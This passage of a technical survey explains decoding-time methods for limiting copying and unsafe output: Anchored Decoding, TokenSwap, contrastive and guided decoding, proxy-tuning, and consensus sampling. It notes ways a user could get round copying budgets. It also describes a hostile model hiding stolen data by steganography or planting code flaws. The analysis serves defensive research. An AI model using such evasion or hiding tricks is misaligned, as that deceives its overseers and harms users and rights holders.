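This blend is 1.84 bits from the reference model, so the program would choose it if the budget were 1.84 bits. The novel's word becomes much less likely, and the good alternative rises from 0.09 to 0.32, whereas an ordinary average of the two models would have left it at 0.09. The geometric mean favours words that are reasonably likely under both models, which helps the text stay fluent as it moves away from the novel.

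### From one token to a whole answer

The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers that the first model writes. If the divergence at each token stays within that token's budget, the divergence for the whole answer can't exceed the sum of those budgets. With a budget of k bits per token and at most n tokens, that sum is K = kn, and the system is near access-free in the KL sense.

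Anchored Decoding works token by token because finding the best distribution over whole answers would mean searching through every possible text. He and colleagues accept that the best choice at each step may not produce the best distribution overall.

### Saved budget and prefix debt

The two models agree on many tokens, which use almost none of the budget, while a rare name or an unusual phrase may use several bits. A fixed allowance for every token would therefore be wasteful, so the program carries unused budget forward. He and colleagues call this rule adaptive banking.

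It also starts some answers in debt. For each token of the prompt, the program computes the log ratio of the generator's probability to the reference model's, then averages the five largest positive values. A page from a memorised novel usually contains a few words that the generator predicts confidently and the reference model doesn't, so it produces a large debt. The budget for the t-th token is

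k_t = max(0, k·t − bits already spent − debt)

With an allowance of 2 bits per token and a debt of 7 bits, an answer might begin like this:

| Token | Total allowance | Already spent | Budget | Spent on this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The reference model writes the first three tokens alone. By the sixth token, the program has saved enough divergence budget to spend almost twice the normal per-token allowance, k. Neither adjustment raises the total budget, because the divergence spent after t tokens never exceeds k·t.

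The debt makes the program strictest at the start, where He and colleagues found that most copying begins. They also tested whether divergence between the models is a good sign of memorisation, by comparing prompts from copyrighted books with biography requests and with Reddit stories posted after the generator's training data ended. The books produced the largest divergences, especially among the highest values. Divergence is an imperfect sign, though, because the models also diverge when the generator has learned a rare fact that the reference model hasn't.

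### A reference model trained on licensed text

The two models can be blended directly only if they divide text into the same tokens, and models trained on licensed text often use their own vocabularies. He and colleagues therefore trained TinyComma 1.8B, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that uses the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1. They trained it on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed writing. They also used Comma 7B, an existing model that has its own vocabulary and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

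When the two models use different tokenizers, Anchored Decoding blends them one byte at a time. An English token is about four bytes long. An existing method called ByteSampler groups the possible next tokens by their next byte and adds up the probabilities in each group. This gives an exact next-byte distribution for each model, and the same blending, saving and debt rules apply to these distributions.

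The reference model can still learn a protected line from an openly licensed blog post that quotes it. Both models then assign the line high probability, so reproducing it uses almost none of the budget.

### CP-Fuse and TokenSwap

Two earlier methods also combine models token by token, but neither lets the operator choose a budget. CP-Fuse, by Abad and colleagues, shifts weight between two models trained on different protected works. At each step it minimises the larger of the two divergences from these models, counting the divergence accumulated over the text so far. The result is again a weighted product of the two models' probabilities. If the text so far is more probable under the first model, the next token is drawn either from a mix that equalises the two models' expected log-likelihoods or from the second model alone.

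*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs* (Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi, 2025) introduces TokenSwap, which relies on the observation that very small models memorise little but handle grammar well. The method uses a small model to divide probability among 110 common words, such as "the", "of" and "was", while the generator sets the group's total probability. If the generator gives "the" 0.8 and "a" 0.1, and the small model rates the two equally, each ends up with 0.45. Words outside the group keep their original probabilities.

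Prashant and colleagues prove that a memorised passage of l tokens remains reproducible with probability at most

e^(−γ(1−β)l)

where γ is the share of ordinary text made up of the swapped words, and β is the average share of the group's probability that belongs to its likeliest word. With illustrative values of γ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, the limit for 100 tokens is about one in nine million. The proof treats each swapped word as an independent chance to break the passage, and it uses the average frequency of such words. A list of names or a line of code may contain none of them, and TokenSwap would then leave it untouched.

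The TokenSwap paper's own stress test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained for 50 passes over 2,000 texts. TokenSwap cut exact reproduction from 83 to 0.1 per cent for stories and from 94 to 1.8 per cent for mathematical abstracts.

### Copying, fluency and factuality

He and colleagues paired each of their two reference models with three generators: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. For the copying test, they gave each system passages from 16 novels still under copyright and asked it to continue. Six measures compared the result with the novel's actual continuation, including the longest run of identical words. The overall score is the percentage of the gap in copying between the generator and the reference model that a method closes. A score of 100 per cent means the system copies no more than the reference model.

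GPT-4.1 mini rated the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5. The systems also wrote biographies of 183 people, and GPT-4.1 mini checked each claim against web search results. The factuality score is the share of claims that the results supported.

The paper's budgets are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The table converts them to bits for TinyComma 1.8B with Llama 3.1 70B and gives the average reduction over the six copying measures.

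| System | Copying gap closed | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model alone | 100% | 0.09 | 3.02 |
| CP-Fuse | 97% | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| TokenSwap | 93% | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding, 2.9 bits per token | 98% | 0.52 | 3.93 |
| Anchored Decoding, 4.3 bits per token | 94% | 0.53 | 4.01 |
| Anchored Decoding, 7.2 bits per token | 80% | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| Generator alone | 0% | 0.52 | 4.04 |

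The paper's main comparison uses each method's best result among settings that close at least 75 per cent of the gap. Anchored Decoding's best result comes from the 7.2-bit setting, which is nearly as good as the generator on both quality measures and far better than the reference model. Its lead over TokenSwap and CP-Fuse is less clear-cut than it looks, because both methods copied much less at the settings that produced their reported scores.

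At equal levels of copying, Anchored Decoding still performs better. At 4.3 bits it closes slightly more of the gap than TokenSwap and has better factuality and fluency, and at 2.9 bits it does the same against CP-Fuse. An operator would also have little reason to choose 7.2 bits over 4.3, because the looser budget allows more copying and adds almost no quality. By one measure of word overlap, 5.6 per cent of continuations were close to the novel at 7.2 bits, compared with 1.9 per cent at 4.3 bits and 27.3 per cent for the unprotected generator.

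CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage in this test. It is designed for two equally capable models, but here it had to balance a strong generator against a weak reference model, which pulls the text towards poor writing. He and colleagues acknowledge that this setup departs from the method's assumptions, so the 0.20 is weak evidence of how CP-Fuse would perform with two strong models.

Anchored Decoding took about 1.1 times as long as the generator alone, compared with 1.3 times for the two competing methods. The reference model is so small that it adds only 2.6 per cent to the computation. The byte-level version takes 1.5 times as long as the generator alone, and computing the prefix debt delays the first byte by more than three seconds. Leaving out the debt removes this delay and reduces the running time to 1.2 times.

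Under the same 75 per cent requirement, Anchored Decoding led on both measures for all five other pairs, scoring 0.48 to 0.56 on factuality and 4.23 to 4.46 on fluency. TokenSwap came close on factuality for Comma 7B with Llama 3.1, at 0.49 against 0.52. The Llama 3.1 pairs are the more demanding test because Qwen and Llama 4 Scout seldom copied without protection, with 5 and 3 per cent of their continuations close to the novel. The detailed results printed for Comma 7B with Llama 4 Scout are identical to those for TinyComma with the same generator, evidently by mistake, so only summary scores are available for that pair.

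All of these scores are averages over three runs, which can easily miss rare copying. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues say in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that a reliable estimate by plain sampling can require up to about 100,000 samples per passage.

### Which parts of the method matter

He et al. removed or replaced each part in turn, using TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, and compared the resulting trade-offs between copying and quality.

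- **Blending.** A simpler program used the generator whenever its divergence was within the budget and otherwise switched entirely to the reference model. It did worse than blending. So did a program that let the reference model write a fixed number of opening tokens and then handed over to the generator.
- **Prefix debt.** Results were worse without the debt, and also when the program averaged the log ratios of all prompt tokens instead of the largest few. Averaging over one, three, five or seven of them made little difference.
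- **Saved budget.** A fixed allowance for each token did worse than carrying budget forward. Letting the generator write freely until it had used up the whole budget also did worse.

Sample outputs suggest how the method can work even with a loose budget. One prompt stops in the middle of a sentence from Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*. The generator continues with the novel's own words, while the reference model ends the sentence. At the settings shown from 1.4 to 14.4 bits per token, the blend also ends the sentence and then tells a different story. Changing the first token was apparently enough to stop the generator from reproducing the memorised passage. At 21.6 bits, the blend copies the novel just as the generator does.

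This doesn't always work. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, with a budget of 4.3 bits per byte, the blend changed the first few words, but the generator soon returned to the novel's text and reproduced several sentences.

### What the reference model's ignorance costs

A tight budget makes the system share the reference model's mistakes. Asked for a biography of the South Korean singer IU, TinyComma describes an American man who belongs to the Black Eyed Peas. With 0.7 bits per token, the blended model describes IU as a woman but gives her birthplace as Los Angeles. With 1.4 bits, it describes her as South Korean. Average factuality also rises with the budget, from 0.10 at 0.14 bits to 0.43 at 1.4 bits and 0.52 at 2.9 bits. It rises more slowly for obscure people, whom the reference model is least likely to describe accurately.

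The reference model doesn't need to be able to do a task itself. On a test of writing short computer programs, TinyComma solved 1.8 per cent of the problems and Llama 3.1 solved 50.6 per cent. With a budget of 2.2 bits per token, the blend solved 48.8 per cent. It lost a little more quality on news summaries, with an overlap score of 0.139 against the generator's 0.156. VALID lost many more correct answers on unfamiliar exam questions. One likely reason is that the reference model in Anchored Decoding reads the prompt and the text so far, so most tokens use little of the budget.

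### What the budget guarantees

Answers can be up to 200 tokens long, so at the 7.2-bit setting the budget for a whole answer is 1,443 bits. Whether that limits copying depends on how improbable the protected passage is under the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives each token of a novel a probability of about 1 in 32, or 5 bits of surprisal. A 200-token passage then has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A system that recited this passage every time would have a KL divergence of 1,000 bits from the reference model, well within the budget, so the guarantee permits it. The guarantee would rule this out only if the surprisal averaged more than 7.2 bits per token, a typical probability below 1 in 148. The byte-level results are no better. For Comma 7B with Llama 3.1, the reported scores match a setting with a total budget of about 2,300 bits.

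A smaller KL budget does limit copying, but only weakly. Let a be the probability that the system produces some event, such as a copied passage, and b the probability that the reference model does. A derivation in *ThinkSafe* (2026) splits all outputs into two groups and shows that the KL divergence is at least

a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

It follows that a can't exceed (K + 1) / log₂(1/b). For the passage above, a budget of 289 bits, or 1.4 per token, limits a to 29 per cent.

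KL divergence allows this much because it is an average. A system that copied the passage in one answer out of a hundred, and otherwise wrote exactly like the reference model, would have a KL divergence of only 9.9 bits, about a third of the strictest budget in the experiments. The KL limit that Vyas and colleagues prove is little help here, because it depends on log ratios staying near their average, and a copied passage has a log ratio far above the small ones of ordinary answers.

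Anchored Decoding is stricter than its theorem guarantees, because the program enforces the budget throughout every answer it writes. A system like the one just described would therefore run out of budget partway through the passage. If every token of the passage has 5 bits of surprisal, a budget of 1.4 bits per token allows the copied tokens a typical probability of at most about 0.48, so the probability of copying all 200 is below 2⁻²⁰⁹. At 4.3 bits per token, the same calculation gives about one in 700,000. These limits apply to one exact wording, and they weaken if a few tokens account for most of the surprisal. At 7.2 bits per token there is no limit, because copying each token with certainty uses only 5 bits.

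At the paper's main setting, the method therefore reduces measured copying, but no useful proof supports that protection. As He and colleagues say, the guarantee is not a legal certification of non-infringement.

### A worst-case budget

He and colleagues also derive a version that uses the maximum divergence. It replaces the geometric mean with a cap:

P(v) = min(c · L(v), 2^(k_t) · G(v))

The program multiplies the generator's probabilities by a factor c and lowers any that exceed the cap to the cap, with c chosen so that the results add up to one. In the three-word example, the same budget of 1.84 bits gives the novel's word a probability of 0.04, the good alternative 0.32 and the dull word 0.64. The geometric mean gave the novel's word 0.34, or 34 times its probability under the reference model, whereas the cap allows at most 3.6 times.

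The per-token limits again add up to K, and the central inequality then applies to any set of outputs, including near-copies. The next table compares the two theorems' guarantees for the 200-token passage with 5 bits of surprisal per token. The measured reductions are for the KL version.

| Bits per token | Bits per answer | Copying gap closed | Limit from KL divergence | Limit from maximum divergence |
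|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 29 | 100% | 3% | 2⁻⁹⁷¹ |
| 1.4 | 289 | 99.8% | 29% | 2⁻⁷¹¹ |
| 2.9 | 577 | 98% | 58% | 2⁻⁴²³ |
| 4.3 | 866 | 94% | 87% | 2⁻¹³⁴ |
| 7.2 | 1,443 | 80% | none | none |

With a moderate budget, the worst-case version replaces a weak guarantee with a very strong one. In the experiments, it had a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version, but a worse trade-off between copying and factuality. A cap makes rare facts harder to produce, because the one word that states the fact may need a very high ratio.

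He and colleagues prefer KL divergence because courts look for substantial similarity between works, and they consider a worst-case limit too restrictive when a single token can trigger it. Their argument is fair about the loss of quality but weaker about the guarantee, since substantial similarity is the kind of event that a limit on maximum divergence controls and a limit on the average may miss.

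### How saved budget weakens the limit

Carrying budget forward improves the results but allows copying late in an answer. In the 1.4-bit setting, if the two models agree closely on the first 150 tokens, the program has up to 216 unused bits, and the last 50 tokens add another 72. Copying a 50-token passage with 5 bits of surprisal per token takes 250 bits, so the program has enough budget to copy the whole passage, even in the worst-case version. Under a fixed allowance, those 50 tokens could use only 72 bits, and the worst-case limit on the probability of copying the passage would be 2⁻¹⁷⁸.

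A user might exploit this by asking for a page of predictable text followed by a passage from a novel. The literal-copying tests don't cover such requests. They all ask for an immediate continuation, when no unused budget has built up and the prefix debt is still outstanding. A request that names a book without quoting it might also produce little debt, since the request may not contain text that the generator has memorised.

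Each new answer also gets a new budget, and Cohen showed that a user can still assemble a protected work from several answers when the limit applies to each one separately. Prefix debt offers some defence against a user who pastes in the last passage to get the next one, because each pasted passage gives the program new evidence of memorisation. However, when the allowance is large, the debt delays the generator by only a few tokens.

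## Contrastive decoding and guided generation

Anchored Decoding keeps a capable generator close to a weaker model, whereas contrastive decoding steers it away by favouring words to which the generator gives a much higher probability than the weaker model does. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to improve writing quality, not safety. Small language models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so a word to which a small model gives a relatively high probability may be the start of a repetition or digression.

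### Scoring words by contrast

The large model is called the expert and the small one the amateur. At each step, the program gives every candidate token v the score

score(v) = log E(v) − log A(v)

where E and A are the probabilities that the expert and the amateur assign to the token, given the text so far. The score is the log likelihood ratio for one token. The program ignores any token that fails a plausibility mask:

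E(v) ≥ α · (the expert's highest probability for any token)

The setting α lies between 0 and 1, and Li, Holtzman and colleagues used 0.1. Suppose the expert considers three tokens.

| Token | Expert, E | Amateur, A | Ratio, E/A | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | −0.26 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 6.64 |

With α = 0.1, the mask requires a probability of at least 0.05. All three tokens pass, and the program picks the third because it has the highest ratio. A likelihood cap of 1 bit accepts ratios up to 2, so it would accept only the first token, which has the lowest contrastive score.

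Raising α to 0.3 lifts the minimum to 0.15 and removes the third token. The program then picks the second, whose ratio of 4 is still twice the cap. When α is above 0.8, only the first token is left, and the method becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the generator's most likely token.

The difference in direction matters if the weak model is a reference model trained on permitted text. In the earlier example of a memorised novel, the generator gave the novel's next word 90 times the probability that the reference model did. Contrastive decoding would choose that word because of the high ratio, which a cap treats as a sign of copying.

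### Why the mask is necessary

The mask removes tokens with very low probability under the expert, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. In one example from Li, Holtzman and colleagues, the meaningless token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. Its ratio of nearly 40,000 was higher than that of any sensible continuation.

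The mask also prevents errors on easy choices. After the first half of the word "unicorn", both models give the second half a probability of about 0.99, so its score is almost zero and many wrong tokens score higher. But the expert can give no other token more than about 0.01, so the mask leaves only the correct one.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles, news and stories. The models received the first 32 words of a passage and wrote the next 256 tokens. One measure was MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human-written ones, up to a maximum of 1. On Wikipedia articles, with a 13-billion-parameter expert and a 125-million-parameter amateur, contrastive decoding scored 0.91. Nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the most likely tokens, scored 0.89, and greedy decoding scored 0.08 because it kept repeating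 itself.

Human raters noticed a bigger difference. On average, they preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. In a separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter expert, removing the mask cut MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.01.

These experiments used GPT-2 and OPT, which are now very old models, but they show that the results depend heavily on the choice of amateur. The best results came from pairing the largest expert with the smallest amateur in the same family. An even cruder amateur, which predicted each word from the previous two, lowered MAUVE to 0.73 because its mistakes no longer resembled the expert's. The method also made the large model's summaries worse, because it penalised the choices of a small model that was trained to summarise and already wrote decent summaries.

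*Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela, 2025) argues that one amateur model captures only some of the ways text can go wrong. Its method combines several amateur models, which can include ones trained on toxic or informal writing.

### Steering with two small models

Guided generation takes the difference between two small models and applies it to a large one. In its general form, the probability of the next token v is

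p(v) ∝ p_large(v) · (p_tuned(v) / p_untuned(v))^β

The tuned model has extra training in the desired behaviour that the untuned one lacks. Tokens that this training made more likely also become more likely in the large model's output. β sets the strength of the steering, and the program rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to one. Some versions replace the untuned model with one trained on unwanted text.

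For example, suppose a large model gives an insult a probability of 0.6 and a polite word 0.4. A small model trained on civil comments gives them 0.02 and 0.2, and one trained on toxic comments gives them 0.2 and 0.1. The ratio of the civil model's probability to the toxic model's is 0.1 for the insult and 2 for the polite word. At β = 1, the insult's probability falls to 7 per cent, and at β = 2 it falls to 0.4 per cent.

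*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare et al., 2020) is an early example of guided generation. It uses one small model that can predict text under either of two labels, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". For each candidate token, GeDi calculates how probable the text would be under each label, then uses Bayes' rule to turn these two figures into a probability that the text is non-toxic. If the text is r times as probable under the non-toxic label, and both labels are equally common, that probability is r / (1 + r). GeDi raises this probability to a power and multiplies the result by the large model's probability for the token. It also corrects for length and discards some of the tokens most likely to be toxic.

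This is fast because the small model scores its entire vocabulary at once, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to process the text again for each candidate token. GPT-2 XL took 0.095 seconds per token with a 345-million-parameter guide, 0.060 without a guide, and 3.1 with an earlier method that adjusted the large model's internal state at every step. In human ratings of 100 samples per system, average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale of 1 to 3, and the rated quality of the writing rose slightly.

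GeDi also shows why the difference between two predictions is more useful than either alone. Krause and colleagues trained a small model on film reviews labelled by sentiment, then used it to continue books in a positive tone. When the small model generated the text itself, raters thought 61 per cent of the passages looked like film reviews. When it guided GPT-2 XL instead, the figure was 2 per cent, because words typical of reviews were about equally likely under both labels and so their effect cancelled out.

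### DExperts and the clean model's limits

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments and another on about 160,000 toxic ones, then used the ratio of the two models' probabilities to steer GPT-2 Large. Each system generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and an automatic classifier checked whether at least one of the 25 was toxic. In the table, perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a larger GPT-2 model, and a lower figure usually means more fluent writing.

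| System | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic model alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, toxic guide only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small guides | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large guides | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The small guides worked about as well as the large ones, though the text was less fluent. DExperts also needs little data. After three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments, using one processor, it reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. It was equally effective on a small version of GPT-3, although OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

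The non-toxic model did poorly by itself because it began as ordinary GPT-2, and training on civil comments had not removed what GPT-2 had already learned. It would also make a poor reference model for a cap, because its probability of producing toxic text is high. The same model works for steering because steering uses only the difference between it and its toxic counterpart.

### Proxy-tuning

Companies usually train a raw language model further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. This is expensive for a very large model and impossible for anyone without its weights. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) instead used the effect of this training on a smaller model to adjust the larger model's outputs. They divided the probabilities of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by those of its raw version, then multiplied the raw 70-billion-parameter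 model's probabilities by this ratio, with β = 1.

| Test | 7B chat model | Raw 70B model | Proxy-tuned 70B | 70B chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic responses | 0% | 67.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Misleading questions, written answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

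"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" reports that proxy-tuning closed 88 per cent of the average gap between the raw model and the chat model, and 91 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter version. Results varied widely by task. Proxy-tuning did better than the real chat model on written answers to misleading questions but closed only about half of the gap on arithmetic.

Programming gave the weakest results. With a 7-billion-parameter code model as the guide, the steered 70-billion-parameter model solved 70.7 per cent of the problems on one benchmark and 50.6 per cent on another. Running the large model added almost nothing, since the guide alone scored 68.9 and 53.6 per cent. A 70-billion-parameter model trained directly scored 89.2 and 67.6 per cent.

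Liu, Han and colleagues also steered GPT-3.5, whose weights were private, on multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent. This small gain somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because they had trained the guide on articles retrieved for the same questions.

Proxy-tuning originally required all the models to divide text into the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction with ByteSampler, which Anchored Decoding also uses. In its experiments, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination outperformed both Llama alone and the small tuned model.

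A more recent system, *LLMdoctor* (2026), uses a 7-billion-parameter model to guide models of up to 70 billion parameters. With the largest model, its win rate against a fixed opponent was 82.5 per cent, compared with 82.0 per cent for a model trained directly on human preferences. The two results are effectively tied, but *LLMdoctor* does not require the operator to train the large model.

### Making training data

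Contrastive decoding can also be used to write training data, so that the extra computation happens once instead of every time a user asks a question. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a chat model as the expert and the same model before chat training as the amateur. The two share most of their factual knowledge, so the contrast emphasises what the chat model learned about answering requests. Using this contrast, the chat model wrote responses to about 250,000 real user instructions, and the researchers trained other models on them.

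The researchers tested three teachers with three students each. On WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, all nine students did better when trained on contrastive responses than on ordinary ones from the same teacher. The largest gain was from 42.3 to 48.3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, all nine again had higher win rates, though one did worse after a correction for answer length. On the much smaller MT-Bench, only five of the nine improved. An AI judge rated the contrastive responses about as highly as the ordinary ones, so better answers apparently don't explain the gains. The researchers attribute them to a clearer demonstration of how to follow instructions.

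Others have used contrastive decoding at different stages of training. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses it to generate text for training new models from scratch. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses contrastive outputs from 3-billion-parameter models to train models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and reports substantial improvements.

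In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) clean up existing training data. A Qwen 2.5 model rewrites each toxic passage, while a small model trained on hate speech is used to identify words to avoid. The researchers found that ordinary contrastive decoding suppressed too many words and could produce nonsense, so their version changes only the tokens on which the two models differ most, with a stronger correction where the difference is larger. The program generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

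After GPT-2 XL trained on the cleaned text, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 42 to 18 per cent. The true improvement may be smaller, because the same automatic classifier both helped choose the rewrites and measured toxicity.

### Where the contrast does nothing

The most thorough criticism of contrastive decoding comes from research on models that describe images. These models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture, apparently because such objects often occur in similar scenes. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the same model twice, once with the real image and once with a noisy copy, and penalises words that remain likely when the image is hard to see. Another method, SID, removes the most informative parts of the image for the second run. Both methods also use the plausibility mask.

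Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the mask separately in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. The table gives the share of captions that mention an object that is not in the image, for 500 images and α = 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA 1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
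| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the mask only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The mask alone did better than the full methods in every case except SID on LLaVA, and greedy decoding did best throughout. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size, the share of captions mentioning an object not in the image fell from 57.2 to 51.4 per cent for VCD on LLaVA. An earlier paper, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), also found that the mask alone matched contrastive methods on yes-or-no questions about images.

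This explanation doesn't apply to the original text experiments, in which greedy decoding was by far the worst method, and it may not apply to every visual method. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the mask and measured whether the contrast favoured objects that were in the picture. Some methods usually moved the scores in the right direction, while others made large corrections with many errors. Strengthening the contrast helped some methods and harmed others.

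Their results on yes-or-no questions show why accuracy alone can mislead. VCD raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.4 to 76.6 per cent, but it also raised false reports of absent objects from 8.1 to 10.4 per cent. VCD had mainly made the model more likely to answer "yes". Another method, AvisC, improved both figures, raising correct recognition to 76.0 per cent and cutting false reports to 7.0 per cent.

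Results for audio models are similarly mixed. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares contrastive methods with greedy decoding, so a move towards greedy choices can't explain the methods' gains. Contrasting a model's normal output with its output when given no audio raised one model's average on a listening benchmark from 69.6 to 82.7 per cent. On a different benchmark, the same method lowered another model's score from 75.0 to 73.9 per cent.

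The difference came from the kinds of mistakes each model made. In the model that benefited most, the two best methods corrected 41 per cent of answers that wrongly claimed there was no audio and 34 per cent of guesses or refusals. They corrected only 23 per cent of errors backed by specific reasoning and 19 per cent of bare assertions. Contrast mainly helps when the weak version shows the same fault more strongly, which is often not the case for confident errors.

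### Why steering sets no ceiling

Steering multiplies the odds of one token against another by a factor that the small models determine. If the large model gives a forbidden token a high enough probability, the token remains likely after steering. In the earlier example, steering at β = 2 cut the insult from 60 to 0.4 per cent. If another prompt made the large model give the insult 0.999 and the polite word 0.001, while the small models' probabilities stayed the same, the insult would still have a probability of 71 per cent after steering. A cap of 1 bit, with the civil model as the reference, would limit the insult to 4 per cent on either prompt.

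A higher β would lower the figure for this prompt, but an even more confident large model could overcome the higher β. The prompt strongly affected the results when Liu, Sap and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive sentiment. They found that 94 per cent of continuations were positive from neutral prompts, but only 36 per cent from prompts that strongly invited negative text.

Steering can also fail when neither small model has learned the text that the large model has memorised. Suppose the large model gives the next word of a memorised novel a probability of 0.9, while both guides give it 0.01. The ratio of the guides' probabilities is 1, so steering does nothing to discourage the word. A cap would need only one reference model that hadn't learned the novel. If that model gave the word a probability of 0.01, a 1-bit cap would limit the word's final probability to 0.02.

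The plausibility mask doesn't fill this gap, because it only excludes tokens to which the generator assigns very low probability, and an attacker looks for prompts that make the forbidden tokens likely. DExperts similarly limits the choice to the base model's most likely tokens. Proxy-tuning has no such filter, so it can make a token the top choice even if it is extremely unlikely under the large model. Liu, Han and colleagues found this useful for teaching a model an unfamiliar answer format, but it also means that a token's low probability under the large model doesn't limit its probability in the combined output. The inequality for sets of outputs therefore doesn't apply, and an operator can only measure how often bad outputs occur on the prompts tested.

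### When an operator might still prefer it

Steering gives the user an answer every time, and the large model still contributes its knowledge and fluency. The operator doesn't need to retrain it or even have its weights, although the provider must reveal the probabilities of enough tokens. If the definition of unwanted text changes, the operator needs only a new small guide, and they can change β at any time. However, steering requires running up to two extra models for every token, and some quality is lost if it is too strong. In proxy-tuning, answers kept getting more truthful as β rose, but they were most informative at β = 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline more questions.

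This method suits problems where a lower average failure rate is useful and an occasional failure is tolerable. For instance, a company that wants a politer writing assistant gains a lot if rude replies become a quarter as common, but would gain little from a guaranteed cap on them that made the assistant refuse ordinary requests. A publisher trying to prevent verbatim copying, or a hospital whose chatbot faces deliberate attacks, has more reason to accept the refusals that come with a cap. The same arithmetic can also weaken a model's safety training.

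An operator can also steer first and apply a cap afterwards. VALID's proof holds however the generator works, so the steered combination can replace the generator as long as the acceptance test uses the combination's own normalised probabilities. The limit on each answer stays the same. Steering might reduce refusals by making permitted answers more common among the draws, but it could also increase them by shifting answers towards wording to which the reference model assigns lower probability.

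## Consensus sampling: relying on several models instead of one

VALID, PRISM and Anchored Decoding each depend on a single reference model that the operator has reason to trust. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead describes a method that uses several models, some of which may be hostile, and returns an answer only if enough of them give it a similar probability. The operator has to believe that a certain number of the models are safe, but doesn't need to know which ones.

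The method targets harms that inspection can't find. A model could use steganography to hide a stolen credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture, or it could plant a security flaw in a long program. Some hiding schemes come with a proof that no practical inspection of the output will reveal the message. But a model that hides a message has to give an unusually high probability to the outputs that carry it, and comparing its probabilities with those of other models can expose this.

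### The acceptance rule

Suppose there are n models, and the operator assumes that at least s of them are safe. For each prompt, the program does the following:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the n models gives to y.
3. Return y with probability (average of the s lowest) / (average of all n).
4. Otherwise start again, and abstain after R rounds.

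If all the models give the answer the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the program always returns it. If s is 2 and only one of three models gives the answer a high probability, the ratio is close to zero. If s equals n, the program accepts every draw, which gives no protection. If s is 1, the program uses only the lowest probability, as CP-Δ does with two models, so a single hostile model can block every answer.

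Kalai and colleagues define a model's risk as the probability that its output falls in a set U of unsafe outputs. Their theorem is

P(output in U) ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models)

It holds for every set U, so nobody has to write down what counts as unsafe.

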